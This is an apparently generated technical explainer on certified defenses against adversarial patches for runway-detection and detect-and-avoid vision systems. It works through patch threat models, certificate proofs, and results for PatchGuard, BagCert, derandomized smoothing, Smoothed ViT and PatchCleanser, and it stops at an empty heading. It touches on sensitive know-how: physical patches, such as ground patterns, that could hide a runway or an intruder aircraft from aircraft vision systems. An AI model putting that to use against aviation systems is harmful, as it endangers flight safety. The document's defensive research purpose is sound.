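# Certified defenses against adversarial patches on runway and aircraft detectors

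## Runway and aircraft detectors, patches, and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small, bounded area of an image with a pattern designed to make a computer vision system fail. Physically, it can be a sticker, a painted panel or a picture on a screen. A certified defense is a way of running the vision system that comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given object in a given image, no patch of a stated size can make the system miss that object, whatever the patch's pattern. Researchers developed these defenses on everyday photographs of streets, people and household things. They matter to aviation because Airbus and others are developing cameras and neural networks that find the runway during a landing, and similar systems can detect nearby aircraft. A patch that hid the runway or the other aircraft would make such a system fail at its main task.

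### What a detector outputs

Both jobs start with an object detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class label such as "runway" or "aircraft", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the detector sets a confidence threshold and ignores every box below it. Several recent runway systems use detectors from the YOLO family, which find all objects in one pass through the network.

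Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with labelled boxes marking the objects' true positions. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true runway box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size shifted 20 pixels to the right. The boxes share 80 × 40 = 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. The detector's box counts as correct if the IoU threshold is 0.5, but as an error if it is 0.75.

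Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a test set has four runways and a detector returns five boxes with confidences 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. A confidence threshold of 0.5 keeps four boxes. Three are correct, so precision is 3/4, and they cover three of the four runways, so recall is also 3/4. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1 but reduces recall to 1/2. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into a single number by averaging precision over the levels of recall. In this example, precision is 1 when the detector finds the first runway, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed runway counts as 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 0)/4, or about 0.69.

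A runway detector's score depends a good deal on the IoU threshold. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO detector on simulated approach images and measured an AP of 0.967 at an IoU of 0.5, but 0.812 at 0.75. Finding the runway in clean images is nearly routine, but drawing a tight box around it is harder.

Work on patches often uses a more forgiving measure. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) counts an object as found if the detected box covers enough of the true box. The share covered is called intersection over area (IoA). The shifted box above has an IoA of 0.8. A box of 200 by 80 pixels that contains the whole runway has an IoA of 1, though its IoU is only 0.25. A high IoA therefore shows that the detector has noticed the object, but it is much weaker evidence that the box is accurate enough to measure from.

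### Landing and collision avoidance

Airliners normally find the runway by satellite navigation or by the Instrument Landing System, which uses radio beams sent from the ground. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) presents vision-based landing, which uses a camera, as a backup source of position when those signals are degraded, jammed or missing.

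The design that Bougacha and colleagues describe has three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway. Software crops the image to that box, and a second network marks the key features in the crop, typically the runway's four corners. The last stage needs no learning at all. The corners' positions on the ground are on record, so a solver can look for the camera position from which those known points would land on the pixels that the network marked. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write this as a least-squares problem:

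$$\min_{p,\,R}\ \sum_i \lVert y_i - \mathrm{project}(\xi_i;\, p, R)\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the pixel where the network placed corner $i$, $\xi_i$ is that corner's real position, and $p$ and $R$ are the camera's position and orientation.

The solver is sensitive to errors in its inputs. When Theau and Ducoffe ran one on 1,000 approach images, the median position error was about 70 metres with the true corner pixels and about 200 metres with corners that a network had found. This sensitivity is greatest far from the runway, where the runway covers few pixels and, as Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, the geometry amplifies small errors in the image. Close to the runway, the near corners slide out of the camera's view, so Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, train the detector to find the runway's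 edge lines as well.

Some systems do not crop the image. In the one Klushyn and colleagues built at Airbus, a single network returns both the runway's box and its corners, and a filter combines the resulting position with readings from other navigation sensors. If such a system misses the runway, the aircraft loses one source of position. This is serious mainly if the other sources have already failed, which is the situation the camera is meant for.

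Some protection already exists later in the chain. Valentin and colleagues check whether the corners fit the known shape of the runway, and reject the measurement if they do not. This can catch misplaced corners, but there is nothing to check when the detector returns no runway, so a patch that removes the box defeats the later stages without having to pass the check.

Collision avoidance, also called detect-and-avoid, relies less on geometry than runway detection does and more on spotting small objects. The detector must find another aircraft, the intruder, which may be only a few pixels across when there is still time to turn away, and may appear against plain sky or against fields, roads and buildings. No database gives the intruder's expected position, as one does for runway corners. Because the intruder covers so few pixels, even a small patch can compete with it.

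### The patch threat

An attacker with a patch chooses a region of the image from some permitted set and fills it with anything at all. Xiang and colleagues write the altered image $x'$ as

$$x' = x \odot r + x'' \odot (1 - r), \qquad r \in \mathcal{R}$$

where $x$ is the clean image and $r$ is a mask of the same size, with 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $x''$ is whatever the attacker likes. So the formula keeps the original pixels outside the patch and replaces every pixel inside it. All the restrictions sit in the set $\mathcal{R}$, which fixes how many patches there may be, and their shape, size and permitted places. A typical choice is one square covering 1% of the image, anywhere in the frame. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that is a square about 102 pixels on a side.

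Much of the older research on adversarial images studied a different attacker, who may alter every pixel but each only slightly, say by 8 brightness levels out of 255. The result can look unchanged to a person. A proof against patches does not cover these faint changes, or vice versa, because a patch can turn black pixels white and the faint changes can reach pixels outside the patch. A patch is also easier to use against a real aircraft, since the attacker needs access only to something in the camera's view, whereas precisely tuning every pixel more or less requires getting between the camera and the computer.

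Robustness research in aviation can have good reasons to exclude patches. Theau and Ducoffe study camera roll and changes in contrast, and they dropped one standard attack from their tests because inserting local patches does not resemble camera motion. Their results are relevant to turbulence and glare but do not address patches.

A hiding attack is a patch attack that makes the detector miss an object that is there. (Patches can also conjure up objects that are not there, which is a separate problem with separate defenses.) Xiang and colleagues sort hiding attacks by where the patch lies in the image:

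- An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box.
- A far-patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, or about 102 pixels in the image above.
- A close-patch is anything in between.

These positions are in the image and do not always match positions in the world. A tarpaulin spread on the runway is an over-patch, and so is a pattern on the ground behind an intruder if it appears in a corner of the intruder's bounding box, even though nobody has touched that aircraft. Over-patches are the hardest to defend against, and when Xiang and colleagues allowed the patch anywhere in the image, they could certify the same share of objects as for over-patches alone. They also assume that the patch leaves part of the object visible, since neither a detector nor a human can find an object that is completely covered. This assumption is mild for a runway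 that fills much of the frame but strong for an intruder a few pixels wide.

### What a certificate covers

The proof has to hold against every attack in the permitted set. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of the field, treat that "every" as the main difficulty, and as the line between certified defenses and the rest. For a detector, the statement to prove runs as follows. Take an image $x$, an object in it with true box $b$, and a set of patches $\mathcal{R}$. Then for every image $x'$ that the attacker can make from $x$ with a patch in $\mathcal{R}$, the defended detector returns some box $b'$ with the right label and

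$$\mathrm{IoA}(b, b') > T.$$

The threshold $T$ sets how much of the object the box must cover. The main results in *ObjectSeeker* use $T = 0$, so any overlap is enough.

Such a proof is a certificate, and it covers one object in one image. Another runway in the same frame needs its own certificate, and so does the same runway in an image taken a second later. The certificate does not apply if the patch is larger than the stated size, or if there are two patches and the proof allowed only one. Within those limits, it holds even if the attacker knows the detector, its weights and every detail of the defense, and has unlimited time to design the pattern.

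A failed certification shows only that the proof method did not work for that object. There may still be no working attack.

Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects for which the proof succeeds. If it succeeds for two of the four runways in the earlier example, certified recall is 50%, and no attacker within the permitted set can push the number of runways found below two. The attacker may leave the image unchanged, so the defended detector also finds every certified object when there is no attack. A detector that misses many objects in unattacked images therefore cannot have a high certified recall. For this reason, *ObjectSeeker* first fixes recall on unattacked images, at 80% on one benchmark and 60% on a harder one, and reports certified recall at that setting.

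Certification happens on the ground because it requires the labelled box, which nobody has in flight, and a specification of the attacker's patch set in advance. Only the defended detector runs in flight, and it does not indicate which of its detections are certified. A certified recall of 50% is therefore a forecast that, if the images on an approach resemble the test images, about half of the runways in them will be detected despite any patch of the stated kind. The proof also starts from the clean image, while a camera in flight may see the scene only with the patch already in it. *MRCert* (2026) targets certification after deployment, on images that an attacker has already altered.

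### Why test results are not enough

Instead of proving that a defense holds, one can attack it many times, but such tests cannot cover every possible patch. A square patch 102 pixels wide fits into a 1,024-pixel image in about 850,000 positions, which a computer could in principle check one by one. But the patch also has 31,212 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, giving 256 to the power of 31,212 patterns, far too many to check. Testing therefore tries only a few, usually by having an optimiser search for a harmful one, and a weak search can miss patches that defeat the defense.

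The largest recent comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the search matters. It tested 11 defenses against 13 kinds of attack on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. The attacks targeted the detection of people, not aircraft, and the images were only 416 pixels on a side. Nine of the defenses were uncertified, and most of those try to recognise the patch and remove it, or repair the image around it.

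These defenses did well against ordinary hiding attacks. Without protection, the detectors' AP for people averaged 31%, and the two best defenses, NutNet and PAD, restored it to about 76%. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, however, which is too slow for landing an aircraft. Defenses could also do much worse against a new kind of patch. SAC's AP was 4% on the AdvCloak patch, and rose to 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak. Wider training therefore helps a lot, but a user of the original SAC would have had no warning that it was nearly useless against AdvCloak.

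Zheng and colleagues then tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the patch to beat it. They found that such attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses", although PAD largely held up while SAC failed easily. They attribute PAD's resistance to its large and complicated segmentation model, which is difficult to optimise a patch against. This hinders only one method of attack, and a better optimiser might get around it.

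Other studies reach similar conclusions. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) trained a YOLO detector against patches, designed new patches against the hardened detector, and repeated the cycle. Hardening helped each time, but the next round of patches still kept the detector below its normal performance. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) shows that one set of clothes can defeat several defenses in the physical world. By contrast, *DisPatch* (2025), which uses an image-generating model to neutralize patches, reports better protection against hiding attacks than earlier defenses, with little harm to clean images. Its evaluation included adaptive attacks, and it may prove hard to break, but those tests cover only the attacks its designers thought to run.

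Certified defenses can perform worse than uncertified ones in an ordinary test. When Zheng and colleagues limited the attacker to one patch from a standard attack on the YOLOv3 detector, NutNet and PAD each kept an AP of 87%, compared with 69% for each of the two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. An operator who expected only attacks like that one would choose NutNet. But the 87% is an average against a known attack, and a cleverer attacker may lower it by an unknown amount. Certified recall is usually much lower, but no attacker can reduce it using patches from the set it covers.

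## Proofs from limited views: small receptive fields and voting

Patch certificates were first developed for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Unlike detectors, classifiers don't predict boxes, so a proof only has to show that the label stays correct wherever the patch is and whatever it contains. Certified accuracy, the counterpart of certified recall, is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when there is no attack.

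Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defense against adversarial patches in 2020. It lets every pixel under the patch take any value from black to white and calculates, layer by layer, how far each number in the network could move as a result. If the correct label still has the top score in the worst case, the image is certified. But the possible ranges grow with every layer, and the calculation must be repeated for every patch position. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that this defense reached a certified accuracy of 30.3% against a 5-by-5-pixel patch on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. Levine and Feizi's own method reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. This method belongs to a family that bases each decision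 on many partial views of the image, so that a small patch can appear in only a few of them.

### Counting the features a patch can reach

A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing the area around one grid point. The pixels that can influence a feature are its receptive field, and the stride is the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring fields. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images it usually takes, so a patch almost anywhere can influence most features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) used a patch covering 3% of the image to make ResNet-50 mislabel 99.9% of 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

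The receptive field shrinks if most layers stop mixing neighbouring points. When two layers each combine three neighbouring points, each output depends on a span of five pixels. If one layer instead handles each point separately, the span is only three. BagNet applies this change throughout ResNet-50 and has versions with fields 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide. The smaller field lowers accuracy, because 17 pixels may contain an ear or a wheel but rarely show how the parts fit together. BagNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

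In return, there is a hard limit on what a patch can reach. Take one axis of the image, and let feature number $k$ depend on the pixels from $ks$ to $ks + r - 1$, where $r$ is the width of the receptive field and $s$ the stride. A patch of width $p$ that starts at pixel $a$ covers the pixels from $a$ to $a + p - 1$. The two overlap exactly when

$$a - r + 1 \;\le\; ks \;\le\; a + p - 1.$$

This range contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers, of which at most one in every $s$, rounded up, is a multiple of $s$. So the patch can reach at most

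$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features along that axis, and a square patch at most the square of that number. Neither the patch's content nor the network's weights enter the formula.

BagNet with a 33-pixel field has a stride of 8. A single altered pixel ($p = 1$) gives 33/8, which rounds up to 5 features per axis, or 25 in all. A patch 32 pixels wide gives 64/8 = 8 per axis, or 64 in all. A 102-pixel patch, which covers 1% of a 1,024-pixel image, gives 134/8, which rounds up to 17 per axis, or 289 in all.

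These counts should be read against the size of the feature grid. A 224-pixel image yields about 24 by 24 features, so the 32-pixel patch covers 2% of the image but reaches 11% of the features. A 1,024-pixel image yields about 124 by 124, and the 102-pixel patch reaches 1.9% of them. The receptive field in effect adds a fixed border to the patch, which matters less when the patch is many pixels wide but a great deal when the object is small. On a distant runway 30 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch can reach six of the eight features per axis that depend on any part of the runway.

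The formula counts every feature that could change. In practice, a feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, so a real attack usually does less damage than the formula allows for, but the proof does not use this fact.

### Combining the features safely

A patch that corrupts only a few features can still change the prediction, because an ordinary network averages the class scores over all features without limiting the size of any single score. If "dog" leads "cat" by 2 points at each of 576 features, its total lead is 1,152, and one feature that gives "cat" a score of 2,000 outweighs that lead. Xiang and colleagues examined successful attacks and found that patches tend to produce a few extremely large scores. The classifier therefore needs to combine features in a way that limits how much each corrupted one can contribute.

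Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, maps every score $u$ into the range from −1 to 1 with the function $\tanh(0.05u - 1)$. Corrupted scores stay in the sum, but each corrupted feature can at worst give the correct class −1 and a rival +1, which reduces the correct class's lead by 2. If the patch reaches $k$ features and the correct class leads by more than $2k$ on the untouched features alone, the label cannot change. With 64 corrupted features out of 576, the other 512 must supply a lead of more than 128, which is hard to reach when many small pieces of a photograph show nothing distinctive.

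PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, removes suspicious features instead. It first sets negative scores to zero. Then, for each class, it slides a window over the grid, as large as the area the patch can corrupt, and finds where that class has the most evidence. It deletes that class's evidence in the window and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the largest remaining sum.

Suppose that a rival class has evidence $t$ outside the patch's reach and that the patch adds evidence $e$ inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most evidence for that class. This window holds at least $e$, so at most $t + e - e = t$ remains. The attacker therefore cannot raise the rival's remaining evidence above $t$, which comes from pixels that the attacker cannot change. In the worst case for the correct class, the patch removes all the evidence within its reach and PatchGuard then deletes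 the window with the most remaining evidence. If what is left still exceeds $t$ for every rival class and every patch position, the image is certified.

Deleting a window from an unattacked image does little harm, because the rest of the photograph usually contains enough evidence. But *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) points out that PatchGuard certifies nothing against patches larger than its window allows for. A window that is too small is therefore much worse than one that is too large. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of images against a 1% patch with a window of the right size, and 87.1% with a window meant for a 3% patch.

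PatchGuard's results also depend heavily on the number of classes. Against a 2% patch, it certified 26.0% of images on the full ImageNet, 86.7% on ImageNette and 91.4% on a set of cats and dogs. A runway detector has only one or two classes, which should help. But photographs in these benchmarks usually show one large object, so the high figures are weak evidence of how well the defense would work for an aircraft a few pixels wide.

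BagCert, from Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, reduces every feature to votes. For each class, a feature gives either 1 or 0, and the class with the most votes wins. Let $R$ be the set of features that a patch in some position can reach. In the worst case, each of them gives 0 to the correct class and 1 to the rival, which costs the correct class one vote of its lead per feature. The label is therefore safe if, for every rival and every patch position,

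$$\sum_{i \notin R} \left( v_i^{\text{correct}} - v_i^{\text{rival}} \right) \;>\; |R|,$$

where $v_i$ is feature $i$'s vote and $|R|$ is the number of features in $R$. Clipped BagNet and the original PatchGuard start from networks trained for ordinary accuracy, though PatchGuard adds a round of training with the strongest evidence masked. Metzen and Yatsura train the network from the start to widen this lead. One pass through the network supplies all the votes, and BagCert certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds on one graphics processor, with a clean accuracy of 86% and a certified accuracy of 60% against 5-by-5 patches. A single trained network also gave useful certificates for patches up to 10 by 10 pixels. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, later built small fields and safe combination into a defense for object detectors.

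### Votes from a sliding band

Levine and Feizi restrict the input rather than the network. They blank out the whole image except for a vertical band $b$ pixels wide, run an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeat this after moving the band one pixel to the right. A band that runs off the right edge continues from the left, so an image $W$ pixels wide gives $W$ bands. The classifier is trained on banded images beforehand. For each band, it can vote for one or more classes, or abstain if the band shows nothing useful. The class with the most votes becomes the image's label.

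The name "derandomized smoothing" refers to an earlier technique that classified random selections of pixels. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit, for example, so the earlier technique could only try a sample of them, and its guarantee held only with high probability. Derandomized smoothing uses bands, which are few enough to try every one, so its certificate is exact.

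A band that starts at column $x$ covers the columns from $x$ to $x + b - 1$. It overlaps a patch covering columns $i$ to $i + p - 1$ when $x$ lies between $i - b + 1$ and $i + p - 1$, which leaves $p + b - 1$ possible starts. This is the receptive-field bound again, with $r = b$ and a stride of 1. Call the number $\Delta$. The patch can take at most $\Delta$ votes away from the leading class $c$ and give at most $\Delta$ extra votes to a rival $c'$. The leader stays ahead if $n_c - \Delta > n_{c'} + \Delta$, where $n$ counts the votes on the clean image, or in other words if

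$$n_c > n_{c'} + 2(p + b - 1).$$

An exact tie is also enough when the tie-breaking rule favours the leader.

For an image 224 pixels wide, with bands of 19 pixels and a patch of 32 pixels, $\Delta = 32 + 19 - 1 = 50$, so the winner needs a lead of more than 100 votes. If "dog" gets 150 votes, "cat" 40 and other classes 34, the lead is 110. The worst attack leaves "dog" ahead by 100 to 90, so the image is certified. If "dog" gets 140 votes and "cat" 50, the lead is only 90. The worst attack would put "cat" ahead by 100 to 90, so the image cannot be certified, even though the classifier was right by a wide margin.

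Band voting cannot certify large patches. Even if all 224 bands agree, the lead is only 224, so $\Delta$ must be below 112 and the patch at most 93 pixels wide, about 17% of the image if it is square. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, derive the general limit that band voting cannot certify any patch wider than half the image.

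The doubled margin is also stricter than necessary. Xiang and colleagues give an example of eleven votes in a row, with every third one wrong: C C W C C W C C W C C. The eight correct votes lead the three wrong ones by 5, but if a patch can corrupt three votes, the rule requires a lead of more than 6. The patch corrupts three neighbouring votes, though, and any three neighbours here include one that was already wrong. The worst outcome is therefore six correct votes to five wrong ones, and the label does not change. PatchGuard and BagCert both check each patch position separately, so they can certify cases like this. On ImageNet, this check raised BagCert's certified accuracy against a 2% patch from 18.9% to 22.9%, with the same network and the same votes.

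Vertical bands are weak against wide patches, because the number of bands a patch touches depends on its width, not its height. On CIFAR-10, Metzen and Yatsura varied the patch's shape while keeping its area at 24 pixels. The certified accuracy of vertical bands fell almost to zero against patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high, while BagCert's stayed at 40% or more for every shape. An attacker has no reason to prefer squares, and a flat sheet on the ground looks short and wide to a camera approaching at a shallow angle. Horizontal bands would work against that sheet but would be weak against tall, narrow patches.

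Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, which treat width and height alike. A patch then touches at most $(p + b - 1)^2$ blocks. But there are as many blocks as pixels, about 50,000 for a 224 × 224 image. Even on the tiny CIFAR-10 images, certifying 10,000 images took 788 seconds with blocks, compared with 28 with bands.

### Vision transformers

Bands take less computation than blocks, but a 224-pixel image still needs 224 runs of the network, with most of the computation spent on blank pixels. Smoothed ViT, by Salman and colleagues, replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer without changing the voting proof. The transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token exchange information with every other.

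A transformer saves time because it can leave out blank tokens. With tokens 16 pixels on a side, a 224-pixel image has 196 tokens, and a 19-pixel band usually touches only 28 of them. Each token encodes its position in the image, so dropping the blank ones barely affects accuracy. The transformer is also better at recognising objects from a band, because it can relate the top of the band to the bottom at once, whereas a convolutional network has to pass information across the blank area layer by layer.

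Using only every tenth band reduces computation further. The receptive-field formula then applies with a stride of 10, so a 32-pixel patch touches 50/10 = 5 of about 23 bands. Rounding makes the certificates coarser. A patch 23 pixels wide, or 1% of the image, also touches five bands, which probably explains why this version had the same certified accuracy against 1% and 2% patches.

The table gives results that Salman and colleagues collected or measured on ImageNet. All figures except the times are percentages.

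| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no defense | 76.1 | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 3.05 |
| Derandomized smoothing, original | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 149.5 |
| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet-50 retrained | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
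| PatchGuard, a separate model for each patch size | 55.1 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 3.05 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel bands | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
| Smoothed ViT-B, every tenth 19-pixel band | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |

Some of the improvement over the original derandomized smoothing comes from stopping training earlier rather than from using transformers. Salman and colleagues found that earlier stopping raised the certified accuracy of the old ResNet-50 version from 14.0% to 18.3% against a 2% patch. A transformer of similar size, ViT-S, reached 31.6% under the same conditions, so changing the network added about 13 percentage points. The rest of the improvement comes from using the larger ViT-B.

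Wider bands raised clean accuracy by almost 4 points and left certified accuracy nearly unchanged, although they increase $\Delta$ from 50 to 68 for a 32-pixel patch. Greater agreement among the bands seems to have offset the larger margin. Clean accuracy came within 3 points of an ordinary ResNet-50's, but the defense still lowered the transformer's accuracy by almost 9 points from the 81.8% of an ordinary ViT-B. More than 60% of the images had no certificate against a 2% patch.

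These results date from 2020 and 2021, and later methods did better. ECViT kept band voting and trained the transformer in stages on partly hidden images. PatchCleanser was the larger advance. It covers up the patch instead of collecting votes from small views, and Yang and colleagues described it in 2023 as the state of the art. With a vision transformer, it certified 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, while band voting with 19-pixel bands cannot certify any image against a patch that large.

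### Labelling every pixel

A runway system must locate the runway, and a single label for the whole image does not give its position. Semantic segmentation comes closer because it assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road", "sky" or "building". Band voting is hard to adapt to segmentation because one band may be enough to recognise a dog, but a model cannot label the pixels outside the band without information about what is there.

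*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) solves this with demasked smoothing, which uses a second network to paint in the missing parts. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) lists it as the first certified defense for segmentation. The method hides different parts of the image in turn, reconstructs each hidden part from what remains visible, and gives each completed picture to a segmentation network. A vote across the resulting segmentations decides the class of each pixel. The proof holds even if the painting network guesses badly, because when the patch is hidden, neither network receives any information from it, and the resulting vote is the same as without an attack. The method works with any segmentation network, without retraining.

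The mask set determines how many votes the patch can affect. In the best-performing set, Yatsura and colleagues divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and use five masks. Each mask leaves every fifth column visible (the first shows columns 1, 6, 11 and so on), so each column is visible in exactly one mask. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two of the five votes. If all five agree on a pixel's class, at least three still agree under attack, and the pixel keeps its class.

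Two other sets divide the image into blocks the size of the patch, so a patch can overlap four blocks. One set uses seven masks, arranged so that two of any four adjacent blocks share a mask and the patch affects at most three votes. The other uses nine masks, and the patch can affect up to four votes. Both sets have one more mask than twice the number of votes the patch can affect, so the patch cannot overturn a unanimous vote. With more masks, each one leaves less of the image visible, which helps explain why the columns did better.

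On ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes with 150 classes, the five-column version correctly labelled and certified 46% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image, compared with 32% when it used horizontal strips instead of columns. Yatsura and colleagues suggest that columns work better because most scenes have a clear horizon, so a vertical slice includes everything from sky to ground. Columns may also suit approach images, which have a horizon too.

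The defense sharply reduced normal performance. Mean IoU, which compares the predicted and true areas class by class, fell from 53% for the undefended network to 25%. On COCO-Stuff, another benchmark, it fell from 38% to 22%, and only 30% of pixels had a correct, certified label. The masks still performed much better than single bands. In a test on 200 ADE20K images with a different segmentation network, demasked smoothing had a mean IoU of 19%, compared with 9% for painting in the picture around one visible band.

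The share of certified pixels also overstates how well the method works, because large areas such as sky and road contribute most of the pixels. Averaged by class, the method certified 41% of the pixels in classes that fill more than 20% of the images in which they appear, and 13% across all classes. A runway in the last seconds of an approach is closer in size to the large classes, while an intruder aircraft is closer to the small ones.

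They also built a version that raises an alert instead of correcting the labels. It hides one strip of the image at a time, fills it in, and flags every pixel whose predicted class changes in any of the filled-in images. The labels still come from the undefended network, so mean IoU stays at 53%. The certified share rises to 64% of pixels, even against a patch twice as large, covering 1% of the image. But on clean images, this version falsely flags about one in five correctly labelled pixels.

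## Proofs from covering the patch: masking, recovery and alerts

A second family of defenses covers the patch instead of limiting how many votes it can corrupt. The defender does not know where the patch is, but can mask one part of the image after another until at least one mask must have hidden the patch completely. That masked image contains nothing from the attacker and still shows most of the picture, so an ordinary classifier will usually label it correctly. Identifying that image is difficult because the attacker knows the masks too, and may design a patch that makes the classifier give all the other masked images the same wrong label.

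### Laying out the masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, work out the layout one axis at a time. Take an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide, and masks $m$ pixels wide placed $s$ pixels apart. A mask that starts at pixel $a$ hides every patch that starts between $a$ and $a + m - p$, which is $m - p + 1$ starting positions. The next mask has to take over straight after those, so the spacing can be at most $m - p + 1$. In other words, masks at spacing $s$ need a width of at least

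$$m = p + s - 1.$$

The patch has $n - p + 1$ possible starting positions, which the $k$ masks must share between them, so

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil.$$

A two-pixel patch can start at five positions in a row of six pixels. With three masks, the spacing is therefore 2 and each mask is 3 pixels wide. Numbering the pixels from 0, the masks hide pixels 0–2, 2–4 and 3–5. The last mask moves back one pixel to stay inside the image. A patch on pixels 1–2 falls under the first mask, one on 3–4 under the second and one on 4–5 under the third. With five masks, a width of 2 would be enough.

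In two dimensions, the same calculation applies to each axis. For a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, six masks per axis give a spacing of 33 pixels and a width of 64. That makes 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image. Two per axis make only four masks, but each is 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. Using fewer masks therefore saves computing time, but each mask hides more of the information the classifier needs.

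### PatchCleanser's two rounds

In the first round, PatchCleanser applies each mask in turn and classifies the masked image. If all the labels agree, as they usually do when there is no attack, it returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each mask that led to a label different from the majority. It keeps that mask in place and adds each mask in the set as a second one. If all of these two-mask images get the same label as the first mask gave alone, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

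Suppose there are three masks, A, B and C, and only B covers the patch on a picture of a runway. With A or C in place, the patch is still visible and the classifier returns "field". With B in place, it returns "runway". In the second round, adding A or C to B doesn't change the result, because B already covers the patch, so the defense returns "runway". With 36 masks, this method can return the correct label even when 35 of them give a wrong one, whereas a majority vote would fail.

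To certify an image, one covers the clean version with each possible pair of masks in turn, including each mask paired with itself, and runs the classifier on each result. The image is certified if the classifier returns the correct label $y$ every time. With 36 masks, this takes 666 runs.

The proof needs only one observation. Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one and $m^*$ a mask that hides the patch. The two images differ only under the patch, so once $m^*$ is in place they are identical, and they remain so whatever other mask $m$ is added:

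$$f(x' \odot m^* \odot m) = f(x \odot m^* \odot m) = y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways, and each gives $y$:

- If the first round is unanimous, the label is $y$, because $m^*$ is one of the masks and gives $y$.
- If a dissenter survives the second round, its label is $y$. Whichever mask it came from, $m^*$ was among the second masks, and that pair gives $y$, so no other label can be unanimous.
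- If PatchCleanser falls back on the majority, the majority is $y$. Otherwise $m^*$ would have been a dissenter with the label $y$, every second mask would have confirmed it, and PatchCleanser would have returned $y$ already.

The proof doesn't depend on the patch's content or the classifier's design, so the defense works with any classifier, including ones whose features depend on the whole image.

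An attacker who cannot change the label can still slow the system down by causing disagreement, since the second round may add 36 runs for each dissenting mask. A variant called challenger masking avoids this. It takes two masks that led to different labels, the current champion and a challenger, and applies both together. If the joint label matches the challenger's, the champion is eliminated; otherwise, the challenger is. On a certified image, $m^*$ is never eliminated, because any pair that includes it gives $y$. Each mask challenges at most once, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks. The certificates are the same, but accuracy on clean images is slightly lower.

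### What PatchCleanser achieves

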